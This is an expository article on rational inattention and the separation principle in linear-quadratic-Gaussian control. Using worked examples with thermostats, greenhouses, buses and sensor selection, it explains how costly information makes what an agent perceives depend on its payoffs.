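# Rational inattention and payoff-dependent perception: when what an agent tracks depends on what it wants

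## What does it mean to separate an agent's picture of the world from its goals?

Rational inattention is a theory of how agents behave when information is plentiful but takes effort to absorb. The economist Christopher Sims set it out in 2003, and other economists have since applied it to price setting, portfolio choice, hiring and voting. Its central assumption is that agents choose what to pay attention to based on what they stand to gain or lose. If so, what an agent perceives depends partly on what it wants. Some theories of perception lead to the same prediction through different reasoning.

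Under the separation principle, an older result from control theory, an engineer can design the part of a machine that estimates the state of the world without knowing what the machine is for. This is compatible with rational inattention, though it seems to contradict it, because the two rest on different assumptions about where the agent's signals come from.

### The control problem

The separation principle belongs to the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, LQG for short. A controller has to hold some quantities near a target by acting on them, and it observes them only through noisy instruments. In the notation of Stanford's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* (2009), a lecture from an engineering course, the world evolves and shows itself like this:

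xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ

yₜ = C xₜ + vₜ

Here x is the state of the world, u the action and y the instrument reading. The matrix A describes how the state moves if left alone, B how actions push it, and C which aspects of it reach the instruments. The terms w and v are independent Gaussian noise (bell-curve noise with mean zero) with variances W and V. The controller must pick each action from the readings so far, so as to minimise the expected sum over time of

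xₜᵀ Q xₜ + uₜᵀ R uₜ

Q sets the penalty for being off target, and R sets the penalty for effort. Both penalties are quadratic, so doubling the distance from the target quadruples the penalty. Q and R fully specify the goal, and everything else in the problem describes the world.

The solution has two parts. An estimator, or filter, turns the readings into x̂, the average of all the states the world could be in given those readings. A control rule then sets the action to u = −K x̂. For LQG the best estimator is the Kalman filter, after Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*. At each step it predicts the next state from the model and the action just taken, compares the predicted reading with the actual one, and corrects the prediction by a fraction L of the difference. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear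 Quadratic Gaussian Control*, give the long-run values of the two gains, which up to a sign are:

L = S Cᵀ (C S Cᵀ + V)⁻¹, where S = A S Aᵀ + W − A S Cᵀ (C S Cᵀ + V)⁻¹ C S Aᵀ

K = (R + Bᵀ P B)⁻¹ Bᵀ P A, where P = Q + Aᵀ P A − Aᵀ P B (R + Bᵀ P B)⁻¹ Bᵀ P A

S is the variance of the prediction error, and P measures how much future cost a deviation brings. The Kalman gain L depends on the dynamics (A), the sensor (C) and the noise (W and V), but not on Q or R. The control gain K depends on A, B, Q and R, but not on the sensor or the noise. Two people could compute L and K without communicating, and combining their results would still give the best possible controller.

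This is surprising. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, points out that a guess that minimises estimation error need not be the right guess to act on, so the claim needs a proof. Lee's proof has two steps. First, Lee splits the expected cost into a part that no action can change and a penalty on the squared gap between the action taken and the ideal action if the state were known. Second, because the controller does not know the state, Lee splits this penalty into the gap between the action and −K x̂, which the controller can close completely, and a term for the remaining estimation error. If actions do not influence the estimation error, the controller only needs to close the gap between its action and −K x̂.

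In LQG control, the controller's actions have no effect on the estimation error. The controller knows its own action u, so the term Bu appears in both the true state and the filter's prediction, and it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming, Lecture 6* (2015) states as a lemma that the estimation error depends only on the starting state and the noise, whatever policy the controller follows.

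Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, list early continuous-time proofs that assumed this step without justifying it. A nonlinear control rule makes the data non-Gaussian, and a careful proof has to show that no such rule can extract extra information from the readings. This difficulty does not arise in discrete time, the setting used here. Georgiou and Lindquist prove the step for feedback loops that are well defined on every possible noise path, and they find that separation then also holds for a wide class of non-Gaussian noise, including noise with sudden jumps. For such noise, the estimator is still the conditional average but no longer a Kalman filter.

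### A thermostat with two owners

Let x be the temperature of a room in degrees above the setpoint, the temperature the thermostat is set to hold. The temperature stays constant unless heating, cooling or random drift changes it, so A = B = 1. The thermometer reads the temperature directly, so C = 1. Take W = 1 for the random drift and V = 2 for the thermometer noise. The equation for S becomes S² = S + 2, so S = 2 and L = 0.5. The filter moves its estimate halfway from the predicted reading to the actual one.

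The room could have either of two owners. Both put the same weight on effort, R = 4, but the relaxed owner has Q = 2 and the fussy owner has Q = 9. This gives P = 4 and K = 0.5 for the relaxed owner, and P = 12 and K = 0.75 for the fussy one. The gain L is 0.5 for both because it doesn't depend on Q.

Suppose the filter predicted 2 degrees above the setpoint and the thermometer shows 4. The estimate is 3 for either owner, and the true figure is 2.6. Over the next period, random disturbances warm the room by 1 degree, and the next reading is 0.4 degrees too high.

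| | Relaxed owner (Q = 2) | Fussy owner (Q = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Temperature change applied | −1.5 | −2.25 |
| True temperature, next period | 2.1 | 1.35 |
| Thermometer reading | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| New estimate | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Truth minus estimate | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The goal changed the action immediately. It changed the later estimates only because it made the fussy owner's room cooler. Both columns use the same procedure to turn readings into estimates, and their errors are identical. Moving the setpoint doesn't affect the filter either. In Lee's version for tracking a reference, the controller subtracts the reference from the estimate after the filter has produced it.

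Economists found a close relative of this result before Kalman published his filter. They call it certainty equivalence, meaning that the best rule under uncertainty is the best rule for a world without uncertainty, with best guesses replacing the unknown quantities. According to *Certainty equivalence*, a set of online lecture notes, the term comes from Herbert Simon's 1956 work. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, showed that under certain conditions a planner's first action is the same as if every uncertain quantity were sure to equal its mean. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, a lecture from an open teaching project, includes a numerical check on a one-variable problem. As the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0 to 3, the agent's rule, measured by its policy gain, stays the same, while its expected loss grows with the square of that standard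 deviation.

### The sensor that nobody chose

The theorem takes the matrix C and the noise variance V as given. It therefore assumes that somebody has already decided which aspects of the world the instruments measure, and how accurately.

The Stanford lecture divides the total cost into the cost if the controller knew the state and the extra cost of having to estimate it. In the thermostat example, these are 4 and 2 per period for the relaxed owner, and 12 and 9 for the fussy one. The variance of the remaining error is exactly 1 in both cases, so the extra cost is also the payoff lost per unit of squared error, which we can call the stakes weight. A perfect thermometer would therefore be worth up to 2 per period to the relaxed owner and up to 9 to the fussy one. In the LQG problem the owners can't act on this difference, because the thermometer is fixed. If they could buy a better one,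 Q could affect the perceptual side of the system.

The separation principle can fail when its assumptions are relaxed even slightly. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) studies systems whose sensor readings depend on both the state and the action, much as a camera's view depends on where its operator points it. The usual controller is not optimal for these systems because it chooses actions without accounting for how they affect what it can observe. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) goes further and proves that the classical action can be a local maximum of the cost, meaning it is worse than any nearby action. The analysis includes the case of an action that sets the sensor matrix to zero, so that the next reading is pure noise.

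Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, also separates beliefs from goals. An agent has a probability p(x) for each state of the world and a utility U(y, x) for each action y in each state, and it picks the action with the highest sum of p(x) U(y, x) over all states. Someone who stands to lose more from rain should be more willing to carry an umbrella, but no more convinced that it will rain. This separation is more general than the one in LQG because it holds for any utility function. However, the best action can depend on the whole probability distribution, not just the average. A builder deciding how high to make a flood wall, for example, needs to know more than the average flood height. Like LQG, the basic theory takes as given the evidence that p(x) is usually based on.

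### Putting a price on looking

To treat looking as a choice, one needs a measure of how much looking an agent does. Most of the literature takes its measure from information theory. The entropy of a variable X is the uncertainty about it, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin hidden under a cup has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. Mutual information is how much observing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average:

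I(X; Y) = H(X) − E[H(X | Y)]

Suppose a friend peeks under the cup and reports the side of the fair coin, and is right nine times in ten. The report reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so it carries 0.53 bits of information, just over half as much as a report that is always right. Neither formula includes payoffs, so a bit of information about a coin counts the same no matter how much money is bet on it.

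*Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) describes two common ways to make information scarce. Sims's original model caps mutual information at κ, with no penalty for using information below that limit. The other approach sets no cap but subtracts λ from the agent's payoff for each bit, so the agent maximises expected payoff minus λ times mutual information.

The coin example shows how a capacity limit differs from a price on information. Suppose a correct guess pays 1 and a wrong one pays nothing. With a capacity limit of one bit, the agent takes a full look and wins every time. With a price of 0.3 per bit, guessing blind yields 0.50, a full look yields 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, and the friend's 90% report yields 0.90 − 0.16 = 0.74, so the agent does best with the report. If the prize rises to 2, the full look becomes the better choice, yielding 1.70 against 1.64 for the report.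 The overall size of the stakes therefore affects how much the agent looks under a price, whereas under a capacity limit, multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change its behavior.

Rational inattention extends the classical picture by letting the agent choose its own sensor. Suppose the agent has one bit of capacity and must guess how two hidden fair coins landed. It could learn one coin for certain and guess the other, or get an 89% reliable report on both, with half a bit for each coin. If each correct guess pays 1, splitting the bit is better, earning 1.78 on average against 1.50. If the left-hand coin pays 10 and the right-hand coin still pays 1, using the whole bit on the left-hand coin is better, earning 10.5 on average against 9.8. Changing the prizes changes which sensor is better, even though the coins and the capacity stay the same. Maćkowiak and colleagues let the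 agent choose any sensor, meaning any rule that links states of the world to signals, however blurred or selective, as long as it pays for the information.

### Two places where a goal could get in

In their model, the agent makes two decisions. It first chooses what kind of signal to receive, anticipating how it will use the signal. After receiving the signal, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Payoffs affect which signal the agent chooses but not how it updates its beliefs. Tanaka, Mohajerin Esfahani and Mitter (2015), in *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information*, likewise treat sensing as a separate task when they let the sensor of an LQG system vary.

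Goals can also affect an agent's forecasts. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, study a decision maker that distrusts its own model of the world and wants decisions that hold up if the model is somewhat wrong. It optimises exactly as in Simon and Theil's setting, but it forecasts with a deliberately distorted model that gives more probability to outcomes that would hurt it. Its payoffs determine which outcomes those are, so two such agents with different payoffs could make different forecasts from identical data.

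Whether an agent's wants affect its perception is therefore two questions, which can have different answers. The first is whether they affect the encoder, or sensing stage, which determines which aspects of the world reach the agent and how precisely. The second is whether they affect the estimator, which turns the signal that arrived into a belief. Perception is payoff-dependent if the answer to either question is yes, meaning that its precision or content would differ if the payoffs differed and the world stayed the same. If the relaxed owner and the fussy owner each buy a thermometer, they will disagree on most days about the temperature of the same room. The disagreement disappears if either is given the other's thermometer and its readings, so it comes from the encoder.

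## Why does costly information make perception depend on payoffs?

Sims wanted to explain why economies react slowly to news. Macroeconomic variables respond to one another smoothly and with a delay, yet each also has its own jumpy, random component. Economists had attributed the delays to menu costs (the expense of changing a price), other adjustment costs, or late information. Sims objects in *Rational Inattention: A Research Agenda* (2006) that these explanations fit the data only in elaborate combinations that are hard to connect to anything observable.

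Sims's alternative is that people leave most of the free information around them unused. In *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Tracking Problems*, Matějka and Sims (2011) give the example of interest rates. Anyone with an internet connection could check them daily and adjust the balance in a checking account accordingly, but hardly anyone does. In the 1998 paper *Stickiness*, Sims proposed modelling this neglect as a communication channel of limited capacity between the world and a person's actions. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) put such a channel into standard control problems and found that it can play much the same role as a noisy instrument or an adjustment cost. In *Rational Inattention and Monetary Economics*, Sims (2010) still described the approach as at an early stage, but thought it might give a single explanation for several frictions that economists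 had been modelling separately.

The capacity of a channel is the maximum mutual information between its input and its output. Claude Shannon proved that people can send any kind of data, such as music, text or spreadsheets, at a rate arbitrarily close to capacity, whatever the channel is made of. Capacity therefore limits how much information gets through but doesn't determine its content. Sims (2006) concludes that the agent's objective must determine the content. In many older models of imperfect information, the economist decided what the agents could see, much as the LQG problem takes the thermometer as given.

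The theory is meant for information that is already available. Sims points out that a drug company's clinical trial and a step outside to check for rain might each yield one bit of information, but treating them as using the same limited capacity would not be helpful.

### Two variables and one bit

The simplest version of the argument has an agent tracking several independent quantities. Quantity i follows a bell curve with variance σᵢ², and once the agent has taken in its signals, its estimate of that quantity has an average squared error of Dᵢ. Each error counts according to its stakes weight wᵢ, so the agent's expected loss is the sum of wᵢDᵢ. For a bell curve, shrinking the variance from σᵢ² to Dᵢ takes ½ log₂(σᵢ²/Dᵢ) bits, which means that every bit cuts the squared error to a quarter. With a capacity limit of κ bits, the agent's problem is to

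minimise Σ wᵢ Dᵢ

subject to Σ ½ log₂(σᵢ²/Dᵢ) ≤ κ and Dᵢ ≤ σᵢ²

Information theorists call this a rate-distortion problem. The last condition stops the agent from forgetting what it already knew about one quantity to free up bits for another.

A small extra amount of information shrinks any error by the same proportion, so the payoff it saves is proportional to wᵢDᵢ. If wᵢDᵢ were larger for temperature than for humidity, say, the agent could do better by moving a little capacity from humidity to temperature. At the optimum, then, wᵢDᵢ equals the same number θ for every quantity the agent tracks. Some quantities may have so little at stake that wᵢσᵢ² is below θ even when the agent knows nothing new about them, and those get no bits at all. The solution is

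Dᵢ = min(σᵢ², θ/wᵢ)

with θ set so that the bits add up to κ. Fulton (2017), in *Mechanics of linear quadratic Gaussian rational inattention tracking problems*, derives the same formula as a special case of a solution that also covers correlated quantities. Unlike the Kalman gain, this formula depends on the goal, through the stakes weight.

Take two quantities, each with variance 1.

| Capacity | Stakes weights | Squared errors | Bits spent |
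|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 1 bit | 4 and 1 | 0.25 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 1 bit | 1 and 4 | 1 and 0.25 | 0 and 1 |
| 2 bits | 4 and 1 | 0.125 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 |

With one bit and weights of 4 and 1, the agent does not track the second quantity, so its error there is 1, the same as with no signal. The total weighted error is 2, compared with 2.5 if the agent split the bit evenly.

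Suppose the two quantities are the temperature and humidity of a greenhouse, measured in standard deviations from their usual levels. Two growers can each take in only one bit of information about them. The first grower's crop suffers four times as much from an error in judging temperature as from an equal error in judging humidity, and the reverse is true of the second grower's crop. If the greenhouse is 2 units too warm and 2 units too dry, the first grower will estimate, on average, that it is 1.5 units too warm with normal humidity, and the second that it is 1.5 units too dry with normal temperature. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly to their signals, and their average estimates differ only because the two kinds of error matter differently to their crops.

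One bit is the capacity above which the first grower starts to track humidity. In general, with equal variances, the agent ignores the less important quantity until its capacity exceeds ½ log₂(w₁/w₂) bits. This threshold is 1 bit when the weights differ by a factor of 4 and 3.3 bits when they differ by a factor of 100. The agent never tracks a quantity that has no effect on payoffs, however much capacity it has.

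Under a price per bit, the formula for Dᵢ is the same, but the price determines θ directly. Fulton shows that this changes what happens when the stakes rise. Suppose both weights are 1 and both errors are 0.5, and the first weight then rises to 4. An agent with a fixed capacity of one bit shifts its attention away from the second quantity, and its error about that quantity rises to 1. An agent that faces a price of about 0.69 per bit would start with the same one bit and the same errors. But it acquires a second bit when the weight rises, which puts it in the last row of the table, and its error about the second quantity stays at 0.5. So higher stakes in one area make an agent less informed about others only if its capacity is fixed.

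The same row shows how the theory produces the sluggishness that Sims wanted to explain. Suppose a shop's ideal price moves by 2% for each unit of change in its own costs and by 1% for each unit of change in the general economy. Losses are quadratic, so the stakes weights are 4 and 1. Because the shop partly relies on its prior beliefs, its estimates move on average by only 87.5% of the true change in its costs and 50% of the true change in the economy. Its price therefore moves on average by 1.75% and 0.5%, with some random error. The shop under-reacts to both changes, and its response to costs is 3.5 times its response to the economy, when ideally it would be twice as large. Maćkowiak and colleagues list this magnification as a general feature of rational inattention. In their dynamic version, the reaction is also late because old beliefs keep some weight each period, and the strongest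 response can come well after the shock.

### What counts as a variable

The shop in this example learns about its costs and about the economy separately. But it has only one price to set, and the ideal price depends on twice the cost change plus the economic change. If the shop could receive any signal, it would learn only about that combination. It could then know quite accurately that its price should rise by 3% without having much idea why. Fulton, using an example from Sims, describes how an agent that tracks the sum of several independent quantities makes negatively correlated errors about them, since overestimating one means underestimating another.

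Payoffs can therefore determine which variables the agent thinks in, as well as how precisely it knows them. Maćkowiak and colleagues discuss a seller who sets prices y₁ and y₂ for two products in response to market conditions x₁ and x₂, with the payoff

−(x₁ − y₁)² − (x₂ − y₂)² − b y₁y₂

The number b is positive if the products are substitutes, like two brands of coffee, and negative if they are complements, like coffee and filters. The payoff can be rewritten to split the problem into two independent ones, one about x₁ + x₂ and the other about x₁ − x₂. When b = 1, an error about the difference reduces the payoff three times as much as an equal error about the sum. When b = −1, the ratio is reversed. If the two conditions are independent and equally variable, a seller with a capacity of 0.79 bits or less will learn only about how much better one market is doing than the other when b = 1,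 and only about how the two are doing together when b = −1.

### Choosing among a few options

Many decisions are about which of a few options to take, such as whether to hire someone or which bus to catch. These fall outside the LQG framework. According to *Random Discrete Adjustment*, a 2017 set of notes on Sims's hypothesis, the best information structure for such a choice necessarily makes the choice random. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, work out the exact probabilities. If an agent pays λ per bit, it picks option i with probability

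P(i | v) = P(i) · 2^(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ P(j) · 2^(vⱼ/λ)

Here vᵢ is the payoff of option i in the actual state of the world, and P(i) is how often the agent picks that option, averaged across states. Matějka and McKay write e instead of 2 because they measure information in natural units. The P(i) are part of the solution, because they must equal the average of the probabilities the formula produces. If the options look alike beforehand, the P(i) are equal and cancel out, leaving the multinomial logit model, which economists already widely used to describe choices.

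For the coin under the cup, with a prize of 1 and a price of 0.3 per bit, the formula gives an optimal accuracy of 91%, so the friend who was right nine times in ten was close to ideal.

A second example shows the effect of the P(i). A traveller can take a bus, worth 1 if fast and 0 if slow, or a train, always worth ½. Each bit of information costs ½. The powers of 2 in the formula are then 4 for a fast bus, 1 for a slow bus and 2 for the train.

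If the bus is equally likely to be fast or slow, the traveller takes it on two thirds of the fast days and one third of the slow ones, or half the time overall. If it is fast on only 40% of days, the traveller takes it on a third of the fast days and a ninth of the slow ones, or a fifth of the time overall. In both cases, the traveller thinks the bus has a two-thirds chance of being fast when they take it, and a one-third chance when they take the train.

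These two beliefs also explain why some options are never considered. Beliefs after looking have to average out to the belief before looking, so a traveller who starts out thinking the bus has a 30% chance of being fast can't end up with beliefs of one third and two thirds, which are both above 30%. The best plan is then never to check the timetable and never to take the bus, even though it would be the better choice on three days out of ten.

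If all the payoffs double while the buses and the price of a bit stay the same, the two beliefs move apart, to 80% and 20%. The traveller who starts at 30% now finds it worth looking, and ends up at one of those two beliefs. So someone with more to gain ends up with a different belief about the bus, even with the same starting belief and the same evidence available.

Adding an option can also change what the traveller looks at. If the traveller who never takes the bus under the original payoffs gets a new option that pays 2 if the bus is slow and loses 2 if it is fast, they have a good reason to find out about the bus. Sometimes they discover that it is fast, so they take the bus about 31% of the time and stop taking the train altogether. Matějka and McKay prove that adding an option can make an existing one more popular by changing what people learn. This cannot happen in random utility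 models, the standard family in which people choose by noisy evaluations of fixed options.

But adding a blue bus that is certain to be exactly as fast as the existing red one does not change how often a rationally inattentive traveller takes the train, because the traveller has no reason to find out which bus is which. The ordinary logit model implies that a second bus draws passengers away from the train even if it differs from the first only in colour, and the economist Gérard Debreu criticised the model on this point in 1960.

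### States that the agent does not tell apart

The formula depends on the state of the world only through the payoffs. If every option has the same payoff in two states, the agent behaves the same way in both. Its beliefs do not distinguish the two states either, because using bits to tell them apart would not improve any decision.

Suppose that when the bus is slow, the cause is roadworks three times out of four and an engine fault the rest of the time. The traveller may become more or less confident that the bus is slow, but however much they look, they will still think roadworks are three times as likely as an engine fault. A mechanic paid to find faulty engines would distinguish engine faults from roadworks, but might not distinguish roadworks from a clear road. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, call this pooling of states Invariance under Compression,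 and identify it as the key axiom behind the version of rational inattention that uses mutual information.

The available options also limit how finely an agent distinguishes states. Matějka and McKay prove that an optimal agent forms only one belief for each option it takes. If two different signals led to the same action, the agent would have spent attention on a distinction it didn't use. An employer who can only hire or reject an applicant therefore forms at most two opinions of applicants, however many kinds of applicant there are. In the version that Maćkowiak and colleagues describe, the employer still rarely rejects an excellent applicant or hires a terrible one, and makes most mistakes on borderline cases, where they do little harm.

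### A continuous world and a handful of actions

The traveller had only two or three options. Matějka and Sims study an agent that can choose any number on a line and whose payoff falls as its choice gets further from a moving target. They prove that if the target stays within a bounded range and the payoff function is smooth enough, the agent will use only a finite number of actions.

The agent uses only finitely many actions, which can be proved by contradiction. For the solution to be optimal, a certain average of payoff terms must equal 1 at every action the agent uses. This average is an analytic function of the action, meaning a function so smooth that its values on any tightly packed set of points determine it everywhere. If the agent used infinitely many actions within a bounded range, some of them would be tightly packed, so the average would equal 1 along the whole line. But the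 average can't equal 1 far away from every possible target, because actions there have low payoffs.

In one of their numerical examples, the payoffs are quadratic and the target follows a Gaussian distribution cut off at three standard deviations, which removes almost none of it. The agent uses three actions with about 0.48 bits of information and five with 0.56 bits. The smoothly varying responses of the Gaussian case are therefore more fragile than one might expect from the formula for Dᵢ. However, the agent's beliefs after each of its few signals still look close to Gaussian.

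The shape of the payoffs alone can also determine whether an agent uses a set of separate actions or a continuous range. Matějka and Sims consider a target with a Cauchy distribution, which resembles a bell curve but produces far more extreme values. If losses grow with the square of the distance between the action and the target, the agent always uses separate actions, whatever information costs. It concentrates on rare extreme events, where it could lose most, and does not react to ordinary small movements. With one kind of loss that grows only logarithmically, and a suitable cost of information, the agent uses a continuous range.

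Sims (2006) finds the same pattern in a problem about saving. A person has an uncertain amount of wealth between 0 and 1, decides how much to consume now and keeps the rest for later. With full information, the person would always consume half, so consumption could take any value between 0 and 0.5. In one solution with costly information, the person consumes 0.4 with 72% probability.

Sims then compares two people with different degrees of risk aversion, adjusting the information cost so that they process almost the same amount of information, 0.88 and 0.85 bits. The more risk-averse person learns more precisely about low levels of wealth, where a mistake could leave almost nothing to live on in one of the two periods. The other keeps consumption closer to half of wealth overall. They focus on different parts of the range of wealth because they fear different mistakes.

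Matějka and Sims think this may explain why supermarket prices stay fixed for a while, jump, and then often return to exactly the earlier price. A menu cost, the cost of changing a price, explains why the price stays fixed but not why it returns to the same number. If they are right, the fact that a price rarely changes is not evidence that changing it is expensive.

### What a bit costs

Many of these results depend on measuring the cost of attention by mutual information. The usual justification is a guessing game in which the agent can ask any yes-or-no question and each question costs the same. The cost of learning something is then proportional to the expected number of questions, which mutual information measures when the agent asks efficiently.

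The model's predictions depend heavily on the assumption that the agent can ask any question. Suppose an urn holds 100 red and blue balls, and the agent wins 1 for correctly saying which color is in the majority. If it could ask someone who knows, the question would be equally easy with 51 red balls or 90. Under the mutual-information cost, with even odds beforehand and a price of 0.3 per bit, the agent is right 91% of the time in both cases. Someone judging by eye will find 51 much harder. As Maćkowiak and colleagues note, early experiments on perceptual tasks fit other cost functions better.

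The most common generalisation still bases the cost of information on how much it reduces the agent's uncertainty, but relaxes the choice of measure. The cost is F(belief before looking) minus the average of F(belief after looking), where F can be any suitable measure of uncertainty, such as entropy. Economists call such costs posterior-separable. Denti (2022), in *Posterior Separable Cost of Information*, points out that nearly all work on rational inattention assumes this form, and gives conditions for testing the assumption against choices. When these conditions are applied to experimental data, the assumption looks compelling in some situations but not in others.

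In the published version of their paper, Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2022) identify two narrower families of cost functions. Uniformly posterior-separable costs use the same F whatever the agent's initial beliefs, and cover many cases in which evidence arrives gradually. Invariant posterior-separable costs make learning depend only on uncertainty about payoffs, so the agent still pools roadworks and engine faults, without requiring the logit formula.

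Neighbourhood-based costs, which Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford developed, do not predict pooling. They group similar states into neighbourhoods and assign a cost to telling apart the states within each one, so distinguishing 49 red balls from 51 has a higher cost than distinguishing 10 from 90. An agent betting on the majority color will then make more mistakes at 51 than at 90, even though the payoffs are identical. Its beliefs depend on how similar the states are as well as on the payoffs. Pooling is therefore a prediction about agents that can ask any question, and its failure in an experiment would not show that payoffs have no effect on attention.

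Maćkowiak and colleagues sort the other predictions by the assumptions they require. Random mistakes appear in any model with noisy signals, and in most models where information is costly, agents respond more to the world when the stakes are higher. The exact logit formula and the optimality of bell-curve signals require the mutual-information cost. The predictions that agents ignore some options, use only a handful of actions and track combinations of variables require a wide choice of signals for the agent, but not that particular cost.

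One prediction about stakes needs almost no assumptions about cost. Suppose an agent with stakes weights wᵢ chooses a sensor that leaves errors Dᵢ and costs c, while an otherwise identical agent with weights w′ᵢ chooses one that leaves errors D′ᵢ and costs c′. Each could have chosen the other's sensor, so

Σ wᵢDᵢ + c ≤ Σ wᵢD′ᵢ + c′

Σ w′ᵢD′ᵢ + c′ ≤ Σ w′ᵢDᵢ + c

Adding the two lines makes the costs cancel:

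Σ (wᵢ − w′ᵢ)(Dᵢ − D′ᵢ) ≤ 0

If two agents' weights differ on only one variable, the agent who puts more weight on it cannot have the larger error about it. This holds for any cost function or capacity limit, provided the cost of a sensor does not depend on the agent's goal. Caplin and Dean used the same kind of reasoning in 2015 to design tests of rational inattention that don't require knowing the cost of information.

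The inequality allows the two errors to be equal, and sometimes they are. Sims's example is a prospector who can find out whether there is oil underground only by drilling a test well. The value of the oil affects whether the prospector drills, but two prospectors with different stakes who both drill will learn the same thing. Payoffs can affect what an agent perceives only to the extent that the available sensors differ.

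The inequality also assumes that each agent chose the better sensor for its own purposes, which is a demanding assumption for an agent with limited attention. Maćkowiak and colleagues answer that the theory describes agents as if they had solved this problem, and that it fits best where people make similar decisions many times and can learn what is worth looking at. Drivers, for example, know where to look for road signs and which ones to follow closely, but they are unlikely to look in the best places when the car in front bursts a tire and spins out of control.

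## Which part of the separation survives?

Most of the agents in the previous section estimate quantities that their own actions do not change, whereas a thermostat heats the room it measures. Tanaka and colleagues add a penalty on information to the LQG problem and solve it exactly, so their solution shows which parts of it depend on the goal and which do not.

Tanaka and colleagues study a controller that observes the whole state without noise. It has to keep the expected cost per period within a set limit while using as little information as possible. They measure this use by directed information, which counts only the bits that flow from the state to the action. Mutual information between the state and action histories would also count the influence of each action on later states.

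A controller with three parts is provably optimal. A virtual sensor takes noisy readings of some combinations of the state variables, a Kalman filter turns them into an estimate x̂, and the control rule sets u = −K x̂. The sensor is called virtual because it may be a computation that discards information rather than a physical instrument.

### From the goal to the filter in three steps

The design starts with the control gain. The designer computes P and K from A, B, Q and R, using the same equations as in the classical problem (the one for P is known as a Riccati equation). The information limit appears nowhere in this step. The same quantities also give a new matrix:

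Θ = Kᵀ (R + Bᵀ P B) K

Tanaka and colleagues write S where this formula has P. Θ measures how much loss each kind of estimation error causes. If the estimate is off by e, the action is off by K e, and the middle factor converts the squared error in the action into a loss. Θ is therefore the stakes weight for a problem with many variables. For the thermostat it is 0.5² × (4 + 4) = 2 with the relaxed owner and 0.75² × (4 + 12) = 9 with the fussy one, the same as before.

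The next step is the sensor. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the error that remains after each reading. The long-run cost per period is

tr(W P) + tr(Θ Σ)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. As before, the first term is the cost with a known state and the second is the extra cost of estimating it. The designer looks for the Σ that keeps this sum within the tolerated level and takes the fewest bits per period:

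½ log₂ [ det(A Σ Aᵀ + W) / det Σ ]

The determinants measure the overall size of the uncertainty before and after a reading. As in the previous section, a reading cannot increase uncertainty about one quantity to save bits for another. After finding Σ, the designer can derive the matrices C and V of a suitable sensor from it. The goal therefore influences the sensor through Θ.

The last step is an ordinary Kalman filter for the chosen sensor. Its gain L comes from the classical formula, which contains neither Q nor R.

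*SDP-based Joint Sensor and Controller Design for Information-regularized Optimal LQG Control* (Tanaka and Sandberg, 2015) explains why K stays the same when the objective penalizes each bit the sensor delivers. For any fixed linear sensor, the number of bits does not depend on the controller, because actions still have no effect on the estimation error. The classical theorem then applies to every such sensor, so the best response is always −K x̂. The designer can calculate how well each sensor would perform under that response and choose the best option, which in some cases is no sensor at all.

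This version covered only linear sensors. For the problem with a tolerated cost, Tanaka and colleagues prove that no nonlinear sensor does better. In *Multivariate Rational Inattention*, the economists Miao, Wu and Young (2022) use a similar three-step method to solve the problem with several variables.

Tanaka and colleagues illustrate their design with four state variables and randomly generated dynamics. Q and R are both identity matrices, so the goal puts equal weight on each variable and on each kind of effort.

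| Tolerated cost | Bits per step | Readings taken | Noise variance of each reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 6.133 | 3 | 0.029, 0.208, 1.435 |
| 40 | 3.266 | 2 | 0.208, 2.413 |
| 80 | 1.602 | 1 | 1.775 |

As the tolerated cost rises, the sensor drops whole dimensions, and the remaining readings become noisier. The only reading left at a cost of 80 measures nearly the same combination of variables as the most precise reading at 33. It gives the most weight to the first variable, even though the goal weights all four equally, because the dynamics and the noise also affect which errors are worth reducing. Q and R are the same in all three rows, so the example shows the effect of giving an agent less information, not of changing its goal.

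### Errors that are not worth correcting

In *LQG Control and Sensing Co-design* (2018), Tzoumas, Carlone and colleagues study a more practical version of the problem, in which the designer has a limited budget and picks from a list of existing sensors, each with its own cost. The same matrix Θ determines the best choice. They point out that if K multiplied by an error is zero, the error does not change the action, so it adds nothing to the control cost. The designer has no reason to pay for a sensor to reduce that error.

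Suppose one boiler heats two identical rooms equally, and the owner wants both at the setpoint. If one room is a degree too warm and the other a degree too cold, the owner is uncomfortable in both, but changing the heat would not help on balance. K therefore responds only to the sum of the two temperatures, and the difference between them is not worth sensing. So an agent can care about something and still have no reason to track it. Errors that K ignores now may still be worth reducing if the dynamics later turn them into errors that matter, but this does not happen here if each room drifts back to its normal temperature independently of the other.

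Tzoumas and colleagues also measure how much choosing sensors without regard to the goal worsens control. In one simulation, four robots have to move into a formation but can use only six of their sensors. Each sensor measures either a robot's own position or its position relative to another robot. A method that minimised overall uncertainty led to worse control than one that used Θ, and often did little better than a partly random choice. The gap widened when errors by one robot counted a hundred times as much as errors by the others.

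In a second simulation, a drone had to land, and its vertical position and speed mattered far more than its horizontal ones. The goal-blind method again did worse when the drone could use only a few sensors. With enough sensors, all the methods performed equally well.

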